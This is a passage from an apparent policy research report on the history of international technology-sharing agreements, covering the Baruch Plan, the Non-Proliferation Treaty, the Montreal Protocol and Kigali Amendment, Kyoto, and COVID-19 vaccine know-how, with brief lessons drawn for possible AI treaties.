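The United States would share its knowledge in four steps. It would first disclose the theory that other governments needed to discuss the plan, then most of the remaining science once the Authority existed, then industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to build plants, and finally bomb design. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The United States would lose little by this disclosure, because a panel that included the wartime laboratory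 heads had already recommended eventually releasing all the material in it, even without a treaty.

The plan also left the United States free to decide when to stop making bombs. If the plan collapsed during the transition, the existing plants would still be in the United States.

The consultants were willing to end the American monopoly because they thought it would probably end within five to 20 years anyway. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually estimated 20 years, and according to Zaidi and Dafoe he persuaded President Harry Truman that the monopoly would last. In 1944, two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated the American lead at about four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Officials who accepted Groves's estimate had much less reason to make concessions than those who accepted Bush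 and Conant's.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the UN commission on 14 June that the Authority should have most of the powers the consultants had proposed, though he left open who would own the mines. He also wanted fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The five permanent members of the Security Council can each veto sanctions, and Baruch insisted that none should be able to use its veto to protect a violator.

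Baruch argued that punishment had to be quick. A state that seized a plant on its territory might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. But delegates privately called the clause abolishing the veto "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, and Acheson himself thought it pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond with anything up to war without asking the Security Council. If they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not help them.

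The order of steps mattered more. Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over all its know-how, but only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Until then, it would disclose what other governments needed to understand the plan and, after ratification, what the Authority needed at each stage. Meanwhile, one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey uranium and thorium everywhere, including inside the Soviet Union.

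Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned about Soviet resources and then abandoned the process before giving up much itself. Once shared, the survey results would have been as hard to take back as knowledge of bomb design, so Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to make the first irreversible concession.

### The Soviet answer

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counter-proposal that reversed the order. Only the United States had stocks of atomic weapons at the time. Under the proposal, states would outlaw the weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

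| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| American bombs | Production ends at a stage still to be decided | The United States disposes of them once controls and penalties work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| American know-how | Passes to the Authority in four steps, bomb design last | Passes in stages, mostly after ratification | A UN committee organises exchanges of information |
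| Violations | Other states see the warning and decide what to do | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National penalties; the veto stays |

According to *Atomic Energy Control* on Papers Past, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and had no right to tell others to accept their plan or have no convention at all. The Soviet position later moved a little, as the historian David Holloway shows from Soviet archives in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center post. In October a scientific adviser warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

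At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's recommendations by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto made adoption impossible. Talks continued into 1948, but the plan was dead by early 1947, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office.

### Whether the offer was meant to succeed

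Zaidi and Dafoe believe the consultants sincerely thought their plan could work. They are more critical of Baruch, saying that he and his team regarded his terms as the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred to have no agreement and keep American superiority for decades. Some historians go further and call his version a propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe say that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it once had and was negotiating only for public effect.

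The Soviet offer looks no more sincere. Holloway points out that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Some forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and thought Stalin knew that Truman would not give up American weapons either. In public, the Soviet government objected that the plan would preserve the American monopoly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing the two technologies, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues saw this as the real reason for the refusal.

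These explanations are compatible. A government that expects to have its own bomb in a few years gains little from a plan that stops its programme now and disarms its rival at an unspecified later date. The United States could refuse to improve its terms because it would still have the only bombs if the talks failed. Under Ikenberry's theory of strategic restraint, we would expect a victorious power to make this kind of offer, but the plan would have restrained the United States only in its final stage. We can't tell whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a plan that disarmed the United States earlier, because nobody offered it one.

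### Congress ends sharing, even with Britain

The Senate had passed an atomic energy bill two weeks before Baruch's speech, and Truman signed it into law as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act put nuclear materials and plants under government ownership and made almost all knowledge about them secret by default. It forbade the government to exchange information on industrial uses with any country until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards were in place. Baruch had also put safeguards before sharing, but the Act made his promise to share depend on a further vote in Congress.

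Britain had merged its wartime bomb project with the American one. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war, but they kept the agreement secret. Most members of Congress did not know about it when they voted on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from American nuclear information. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952.

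In 1958, after Britain had also tested hydrogen bombs, Congress amended the law and the two governments resumed exchanging weapons information. Although Britain was an ally with a written promise, it regained access only after it had done most of the work alone and had results of its own to trade.

### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 secrecy had failed to stop the Soviet Union and Britain from building nuclear weapons, and both would soon be able to offer reactors to other countries. On 8 December President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that states with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. His programme, which became known as Atoms for Peace, did not require the United States to give up any bombs. The United States also no longer proposed that the Authority have a monopoly over mines and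 plants.

Congress replaced the 1946 Act in 1954. The new law allowed private companies to own reactors. It also allowed the president to make cooperation agreements with other countries, provided they promised not to use what they received for weapons. The president submitted these to Congress as executive agreements. The United States signed dozens of them, sold or gave away research reactors, and trained foreign engineers. At a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, American scientists even published the chemistry for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel.

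The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with duties to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check that its help did not serve military ends. Few countries used it as a fuel bank, because they could get better terms directly from a supplier. Its statute reserves seats on its governing board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. The US Senate approved the statute on the condition that the United States would leave if an amendment the Senate had rejected took effect. In 1982, Reagan wanted similar protection from amendments to the Law of the Sea treaty's seabed mining rules.

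### The bargain of 1968

Five countries had tested nuclear bombs by the end of 1964, and governments expected more to follow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it later tests a bomb.

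Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Article II bars the non-nuclear-weapon states from making or acquiring them. The nuclear-weapon states therefore promise to withhold weapons technology, which they already wanted to do, while the others give up the right to develop it.

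Article III puts all the peaceful nuclear material of non-nuclear-weapon states under IAEA safeguards. It also bars every member from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to such states unless safeguards apply. According to the treaty text published by the United Nations, a joining state must start negotiating its safeguards agreement by the day it joins and bring it into force within 18 months. Nuclear-weapon states don't have to conclude such agreements. West Germany and Japan complained that inspection would burden only their industries, and President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA.

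The safeguards are mainly a form of bookkeeping. For each site, the material unaccounted for over a period is

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE,

where PB is the stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock that a physical count finds at the end. Measurements are never exact, so MUF is rarely zero, and inspectors investigate when it is larger than measurement error can explain. The Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb.

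Lilienthal's consultants had thought that inspecting nationally owned plants was hopeless as the main safeguard, and they were partly right. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq appeared to be a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in good standing while it ran a secret weapons programme, much of it at sites it had never declared to inspectors. The treaty still had a great advantage over the consultants' plan because governments were willing to join it.

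Article IV contains the treaty's sharing promise. It recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as a state complies with Articles I and II. Members also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Those "in a position to do so" must help develop peaceful uses, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and with regard for the needs of developing areas. The article doesn't say which technology a supplier must provide, how much of it or at what price. On the scale of sharing terms, it can mean anything from selling a product to transferring know-how on mutually agreed terms, but it doesn't make transfer mandatory.

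Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, although disarmament was half of what Baruch had offered in 1946.

### The Senate vote of 1969

Johnson sent the treaty to the Senate in July 1968. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed approval, and Richard Nixon, then running for president, wanted the Senate to wait. Once in office, he asked the Senate to approve the treaty, and it did so on 13 March 1969 by 83 votes to 15.

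Supporters argued that the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons without taking any from the United States. It did not restrict the American arsenal, open American military plants to inspectors or stop the United States from basing its own weapons in allied countries. The amendment rules also protected the nuclear-weapon states, because any of them can block an amendment and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

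Opponents of the Non-Proliferation Treaty doubted that the Soviet Union would comply and worried about treating West Germany as a second-class ally. They also objected to a related promise by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to go to the Security Council if anyone threatened a non-nuclear member with nuclear attack. Senator Sam Ervin wanted the Senate to state that the treaty created no duty to defend such a country, but his proposal failed. The technology-sharing article seems to have drawn much less opposition. American companies had been exporting reactors for over a decade and wanted to sell more.

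The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and kept its nuclear know-how.

### How the suppliers narrowed the promise

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had extracted the plutonium with the chemistry published in 1955. India had not violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it had never signed it, but the main suppliers concluded that they had been sharing too much.

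Seven of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and West Germany, began meeting in London in 1975. Their group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published export guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to require safeguards on a common list of goods and to show restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export laws. Under American pressure, France cancelled the sale of a plutonium-extraction plant to South Korea in 1976, a year after South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later backed out of selling another to Pakistan.

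The group tightened its rules in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's programme. Members agreed to export reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if all its nuclear activities were under safeguards, and they added controls on goods with both nuclear and other uses. In 2011 they set further conditions for enrichment and plutonium technology. When they sell enrichment equipment, they try to supply it as a sealed unit that the buyer can run but not copy.

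Many developing countries, with Iran among the most insistent, argue that this breaks the bargain. The treaty promised them the fullest possible exchange in return for giving up weapons and accepting inspection, but a group that chose its own members then decided, outside the treaty, which technologies they could buy. In 2008, at the request of the United States, the group also exempted India from the 1992 rule. This let India buy reactors and fuel from abroad much as treaty members could, although it had stayed out of the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

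The suppliers answer that Article IV must be read with the rest of the treaty. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* contains an American statement of this view. According to that statement, states are entitled to the article's benefits only if they meet their non-proliferation obligations, and Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to assist weapons programmes in any way. A supplier that sells an enrichment plant to a government it distrusts could be breaking its own treaty obligations. Suppliers also point to the reactors, fuel and medical technology that members do receive.

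The suppliers' reading of what Article IV requires them to sell is more convincing, because the article never names enrichment or any other technology. Their case is weaker when a state complies fully with the treaty and still can't buy the technology. The treaty gives that state no forum that can order a supplier to deliver. Article IV's wording made it easy for the leading nuclear states to accept in 1968, and the same wording later let them narrow the article without amending the treaty.

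Some draft AI treaties follow these nuclear agreements, but a similar bargain would be harder to strike for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is already spread across the economy, mostly in private hands, and that its dangerous uses are harder to verify. Suppliers can also export a power reactor while withholding enrichment technology. A general AI model that helps a foreign company write software may also help its government attack networks, so an AI leader would find it harder to separate what it shares from what it withholds.

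### A refusal with no technology at stake

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including American ones. Its members share data from a worldwide network of monitoring stations but do not have to share nuclear technology. The United States had already carried out over a thousand tests, more than any other country, and supporters argued that a ban would preserve its lead in weapons design.

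The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Party politics was part of the reason. Sixty-two senators had signed a letter asking to delay the vote, and Bill Clinton also asked for a delay once he knew he would lose, but the Republican leadership went ahead. Republicans also objected to the treaty itself, including Richard Lugar, one of the party's strongest supporters of arms control. They doubted that the monitoring network could detect very small tests, or that scientists could keep ageing warheads reliable without exploding one, and they disliked a ban with no end date.

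In 1969 the Senate had approved limits that fell almost entirely on other countries. The test ban would also have bound the United States, and the Senate rejected it even though it would have changed little in practice. The country had stopped testing in 1992 and did not resume after the vote.

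## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

In March 1988 the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none. The treaty limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap, non-toxic compounds that manufacturers put in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. The United States was the largest user, and an American company, DuPont, was the largest producer. Both supported the treaty and later accepted a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes.

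The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested in 1974 that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Americans soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. European governments did not follow. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. Serious negotiations began in December 1986, and in September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFCs by 1998.

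### Acting alone already paid

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the United States backed the treaty because it expected to gain far more than it spent. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) gives these Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates of what the United States stood to gain, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Countries carry out the Protocol |
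|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0 | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 0 | 1,352 | 3,554 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent acting alone, and $170 under the treaty. The benefits are mostly skin cancer deaths avoided up to 2165, so the estimates depend on very long projections and on counting future lives almost as heavily as present ones. Even if the EPA overstated the benefits sixtyfold, the United States would still have gained more than it spent by acting alone.

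The other $2.2 trillion depended on what other countries did. Without controls, the EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7 per cent by 2050 and 50 per cent by 2100. If the United States acted alone, the losses would be 10.4 and 49 per cent, so acting alone would delay the damage but not prevent it. Under the Protocol, the losses would be 1.9 and 1.2 per cent.

Sunstein concludes that the United States had no reason to cheat, because its own cuts were worth making even if no other country made any. It therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by cheating no matter what the other does. A country would have the same incentive to comply with a limit on AI training only if it gained from limiting its own training even when its rivals did not limit theirs.

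The EPA's table probably didn't decide the matter, since the agency dated its final *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) almost a year after the Montreal meeting. But the White House had an earlier calculation in time. In May 1987 Thomas Moore of the President's Council of Economic Advisers sent officials what he called a lower bound on the benefits. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987) cites the EPA's risk assessment for the estimate that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would avoid about 992,900 American deaths. Moore put the ratio of benefits to costs at roughly 100 to 1, and thought a further 30 per cent cut was also justified, although it would save only another 78,700 lives.

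The State Department and the EPA wanted the full 50 per cent cut, while the Interior Department and the budget office resisted. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled every option that State and the EPA supported. Nobody knows exactly what persuaded him. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) credits Moore's analysis and Secretary of State George Shultz, and notes that doctors had removed skin cancers from Reagan in 1985 and 1987.

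The declassified papers also show that the State Department expected American courts to force the EPA to cut CFCs if the talks failed. The realistic alternative to a treaty was therefore that American companies would bear the costs of cuts while their foreign competitors did not (the middle column of the table). The treaty imposed no extra cost on the United States compared with that outcome.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that national totals are a poor guide to what governments do. The criticism is fair because the treaty's benefits were spread across the whole public, most of it not yet born, while the costs fell first on a few chemical companies and their customers. Companies in that position can often block a treaty, but by 1987 the largest chemical companies had stopped trying to block this one.

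### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont changed its position over 14 years, with the decisive move in 1986.

| Date | What DuPont did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Called the ozone theory speculative, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a threat | Molina and Rowland published; Congress considered an aerosol ban |
| 1980 | Helped to organise an industry alliance against further rules, and soon stopped funding research on substitutes | The EPA proposed to regulate other uses |
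| September 1986 | Supported a treaty to limit CFC emissions worldwide | Scientists had found the ozone hole |
| 4 March 1988 | Told senators that the evidence did not yet justify stopping production | The Senate was about to vote on the Protocol |
| 24 March 1988 | Announced that it would end CFC production | A scientific panel had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere |

DuPont says it followed the science, which fits the events of March 1988 well. A DuPont scientist sat on the panel that found ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and management decided to phase out CFCs within a week of the panel's report.

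It fits 1986 less well. In its statement that September, DuPont still saw no immediate hazard and thought the main uncertainties could take decades to resolve. Firm evidence that chlorine caused the ozone hole came only after the Montreal meeting. In mid-1986, two of the company's experts had found that continued growth in production would deplete ozone under almost every scenario, but this was a reason to cap production rather than end it.

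Fear of uneven rules better explains the industry's position in 1986. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont and other US producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the American aerosol ban, while European companies went on selling. In 1986 DuPont's environmental manager and the director of the industry alliance both believed that strict domestic regulation would come unless industry acted first. The September statement asked for a worldwide agreement and for American rules consistent with it. In 1987 DuPont told Congress that there was no crisis "that demands unilateral regulation", according to Greenpeace's critical history, *Du Pont*.

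Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, because the loss of aerosol sales had left the industry with too much capacity. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. But customers would not pay those prices while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Buyers had little reason to object, since the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

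It seems unlikely that DuPont had secretly perfected its substitutes, as European producers suspected, because the company had cut its research and said in 1986 that it would need about five years. It also faced rivals, including some in Japan, for what the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* called a $2.7 billion-a-year market. Some of the expected profit never arrived because electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, and Congress put a windfall tax on CFCs.

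Smith (1998) describes DuPont as lobbying between 1986 and 1988 for a stronger treaty than governments had planned. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years and thought the science justified a limit but not an immediate cut. Their account better matches what the company said at the time, although they also relied on interviews with DuPont officials, who had an interest in how the story was told.

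The record suggests that DuPont had mixed motives. The threat of American rules made it want a treaty in 1986, the prospect of selling substitutes made a worldwide limit attractive, and new science determined the date of the phase-out. DuPont's position also affected the treaty, because governments found a complete ban much easier to defend once industry admitted that it could develop substitutes in five years. Falkner (2005) sees this as typical, arguing that companies help shape environmental rules through their decisions about technology.

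AI companies could share DuPont's fear of rules that bind them but not their foreign rivals. DuPont's profit motive is harder to reproduce, because a limit on training more capable models would not create demand for a more expensive product that the leading companies were about to sell.

### A grace period and a closed market

CFC use was low in developing countries but growing. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 per cent of the CFCs. The 1987 text therefore let any developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay its cuts by ten years, provided it stayed below that level during the delay (United Nations Environment Programme, *Article 5*).

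That generous allowance would have let India, with about 800 million people, and China, with about 1.1 billion, together consume some 570,000 tonnes a year, when the whole world was using a little over a million. If they had reached that level, their consumption would have cancelled out most of the cuts elsewhere.

The Protocol also used trade restrictions to penalize countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force in January 1989, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to them. The restrictions then expanded to goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members also agreed to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs. A country outside the treaty could therefore lose its supplies, its export markets or both, and each time another country joined, it had fewer countries left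 to trade these goods with.

These restrictions had two exceptions, which East Germany's law gazette, *Gesetzblatt Teil II Nr. 11* (1989), reprints in English. Members could still sell non-members equipment that reduced emissions, and they could still trade with a non-member that met the treaty's limits and reported its data.

South Korea was especially exposed to the trade restrictions because it exported cars, refrigerators and electronics to member countries, and it joined in 1992. The restrictions had less effect on India and China, which could make CFCs themselves and sell them in very large home markets. Both refused to join until richer countries agreed to pay for the switch away from CFCs.

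### The quarrel over the Fund

American officials had repeatedly endorsed financial help in principle, but on 9 May 1990, at a meeting in Geneva, the first Bush administration announced that it opposed a new fund. The Christian Science Monitor's *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking* accused the administration of abandoning earlier commitments over a modest sum. Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, and budget director, Richard Darman, had shaped the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The administration argued that the World Bank already had enough money for the purpose. It also worried that the fund would set a precedent for much larger payments on climate change.

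The administration reversed its position on 15 June, five days before delegates met in London. In *Statement by Chief of Staff Sununu*, Sununu (1990) proposed a fund that the World Bank would run. He set three conditions for any such aid: adequate evidence of the problem, strong evidence that the remedy would work, and reasonable and predictable costs. Ozone met them, and he clearly did not think climate change did. An unnamed official quoted in the Roanoke Times (1990) said the United States would pay $25 million of an expected $100 million.

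Allied governments and members of Congress had harshly criticised the refusal. Washington Monthly's *Beating Around the Bush, Part II* (2015) reproduces two more specific reasons that administration aides gave for the change. Secretary of State James Baker had warned Bush that the dispute was damaging relations with Europe. Chemical company executives had urged Bush to support the fund because it would give countries such as India money to buy the new American products.

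At the London meeting, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and to set up what became the Multilateral Fund. Time's *Letting the Earth Breathe Easier* put the Fund at $240 million over three years, though Sunstein gives an initial figure of $400 million. The share the administration had offered to pay would come to $60 million of the $240 million, a tiny fraction of the $2.2 trillion that the EPA expected the United States to gain from other countries' cuts. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

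The United States had asked for the World Bank to control the Fund, but a committee of seven developing and seven other countries runs it instead. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. The Bank carries out projects along with UN agencies. The amended treaty did address the fear that the Fund would set a precedent, by stating that it does not prejudge arrangements on other environmental problems.

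### What Article 10A required

Developing countries also wanted the technology for making substitutes. The London text added Article 10A, which requires each member to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available substitutes and related technologies reach developing countries quickly, under "fair and most favourable conditions" (UNEP's *Article 10A*). This duty falls on governments, but companies owned the patents. Governments had rejected compulsory licensing, as Maxwell and Briscoe report, so a company could still refuse to sell. In practice, the clause provided for transfer only on terms that both sides accepted.

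Developing countries won something more useful in the amended Article 5. A draft of 25 June, UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990), made their obligations "subject to" finance and technology, which would have let a country claim that it owed nothing until help arrived. Three days later, UNEP's revised draft still had both "subject to" and "depend upon" in brackets, which usually means that negotiators disagree.

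The final text uses "depend upon", and applies the phrase both to developing the capacity to comply and to compliance itself. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the treaty's secretariat that it cannot meet its limits because the promised help was inadequate. While the members consider how to respond, they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it. The leaders did not have to hand over any particular technology, but if they shared too little, they risked losing the cuts they wanted.

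That protection did not lower the price of a patent. In the 1990s Indian companies tried to buy the technology for HFC-134a, the main substitute in refrigerators and car air conditioners. The trade specialist Jayashree Watal reported in a case study of India that patent holders asked for very high prices or set conditions, such as a majority share in a joint venture or a ban on exports from India. By Indian accounts, one seller wanted $25 million, several times what buyers thought the technology was worth. One of the companies, SRF, eventually developed its own process with a government laboratory. South Korean companies also complained of refusals and excessive prices, even though their own researchers had worked on substitutes.

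The Fund's rules allowed it to pay for patents and royalties, but it could not force patent holders to sell. *Widening the gap*, published in the Indian magazine Down To Earth ten years after the Montreal meeting, judged that the Protocol had failed to deal properly with access to technology. The patent holders' refusals are unsurprising, since DuPont had supported the phase-out partly because few companies could make the substitutes.

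Developing countries nevertheless phased out almost all CFCs by 2010. Many of the alternatives needed no licence from a CFC producer. Foam makers and refrigerator manufacturers could use ordinary hydrocarbons, and Greenpeace promoted one hydrocarbon refrigerator design without patenting it. For other uses, companies bought finished substitutes with the Fund's money. The Fund also paid to close CFC factories, agreeing in 1999 to give China $150 million and India $82 million. Under the same wording, followers in AI would be worse off than these countries were if the only useful technology belonged to companies that refused to license it.

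### Kyoto and the vote of 95 to 0

On 25 July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel on the climate treaty that governments were due to conclude in Kyoto that December. It asked the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited American emissions without also setting new limits for developing countries in the same period. The Montreal Protocol would have failed the second test because it gave developing countries a ten-year grace period, yet no senator had voted against it.

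The difference in expected cost explains much of this, although the best-known estimates appeared after the vote. The resolution warned in general terms of lost jobs, trade disadvantages and higher energy prices. The later estimates that Sunstein collects vary enormously. The Clinton administration expected Kyoto to add $70 to $110 a year to a family's energy bill by 2010. An industry-funded study from 1998 put the cost at $2,700 per household and 2.4 million jobs, figures that Sunstein considers wildly inflated.

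The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated in 2000 that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion if rich countries could trade emission permits with one another. The estimate fell to $91 billion with worldwide trading and rose to $852 billion with no trading. Their central estimate of $325 billion is about 15 times the projected cost of the Montreal Protocol, without adjusting for inflation. Sunstein adds that some of the most influential analyses found the United States would have lost overall even if every party had complied. Many governments that accepted Kyoto gave up much less. Russia's limit was its 1990 level of emissions, but by 1997 its emissions were already 30 per cent below that.

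Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein's 2008 version of the article, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable and thinks the comparison plays down how much the two problems differ. Kyoto also had no trade restrictions, so the United States lost little by staying out, and it offered American oil and coal companies no profitable replacement for their product. We can't separate the effects of these differences from those of the cost estimates, because they all gave the United States more reason to join Montreal than Kyoto. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

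### The Kigali Amendment

Many of the substitutes for CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down. Richer countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries have later deadlines. From 2033 countries that have joined the amendment may not trade HFCs with those that have not.

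The Senate consented to ratifying the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, even though it was in effect a climate treaty. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and air-conditioner makers, had campaigned for it. Two American companies, Honeywell and the DuPont spin-off Chemours, were already selling the next generation of refrigerants. An industry-funded study forecast more American jobs and exports. The Caesar Rodney Institute's *Economic Impact of Kigali Amendment*, a paper by opponents of ratification, argued in response that manufacturers had themselves moved production abroad, and that almost half of imports came from Mexico and Canada.

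Ratifying the amendment also added little to what American companies had to do at home, because the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, already required the same cuts. Senators were mainly deciding whether those companies would export from a member country. They raised a milder form of the old complaint about developing countries, voting 96 to 0 to declare that China should no longer count as one.

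More than 160 countries have ratified the amendment. In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies and agreements, including the climate convention on which Kyoto was based, but the ozone treaties were not on his list. In 2025 the EPA proposed giving some users of HFCs more time to change their equipment, but only Congress can change the overall limits set by the 2020 Act. For 2026, the Act holds American production and consumption to 60 per cent of the baseline.

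## Vaccines and medicines: the patent waiver and the Pandemic Agreement

When patent holders refused to license their substitutes for CFCs, many users could switch to alternatives that needed no licence. Governments that wanted to make their own COVID-19 vaccines had a harder time, because companies held both the patents and the practical knowledge of how to make the vaccines. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend the rules that protect both. Almost two years later the WTO relaxed its patent rules slightly and left the other rules unchanged. In May 2025 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement that makes technology transfer depend on the owner's consent. The United States, home of Moderna and Pfizer, had already left the negotiations.

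### What a patent leaves out

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years. In return, the owner must publish a description of the invention. If a government suspends the patent, competitors can legally use the invention, but they get only the information that was already public. They may still lack the know-how, which includes mixing speeds, temperatures, suppliers, tests for detecting bad batches, and staff experience. Companies keep much of this as trade secrets, as AI companies do with their training methods.

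Know-how matters less for an ordinary pill. A competent chemist can analyse the drug, find a way to make it and show regulators that the copy behaves like the original. Governments could therefore lower the price of HIV drugs by overriding patents or threatening to.

Vaccines are much harder to copy. An mRNA vaccine carries the genetic code for a harmless piece of the virus inside tiny droplets of fat. Scientists at Stanford read this code from leftover vials of Moderna's vaccine and published it in 2021, but it is much harder to make billions of droplets of the right size, batch after batch. Regulators also won't assume that another factory's version works equally well, so a new manufacturer without the original company's data has to run its own trials.

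In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but did not offer to share its methods. Its chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, told investors in May 2021 that the proposed waiver did not worry him, because newcomers would lack the equipment, staff and experience to make an mRNA vaccine. His reasoning was sound, though he had an obvious interest in reassuring investors. Moderna could pass on its know-how when it wanted to. It hired the Swiss manufacturer Lonza in May 2020, and within a year Lonza was producing the vaccine's active ingredient.

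### The South African hub

In June 2021 the WHO announced a technology hub in South Africa that would learn to make mRNA vaccines and then train manufacturers in other developing countries. The WHO asked Moderna, Pfizer and Pfizer's German partner BioNTech to teach the hub, and they declined. Afrigen, the Cape Town company at the centre of the project, decided to copy Moderna's vaccine anyway. Much information about it was public, and Moderna's patent pledge reduced the risk of a lawsuit.

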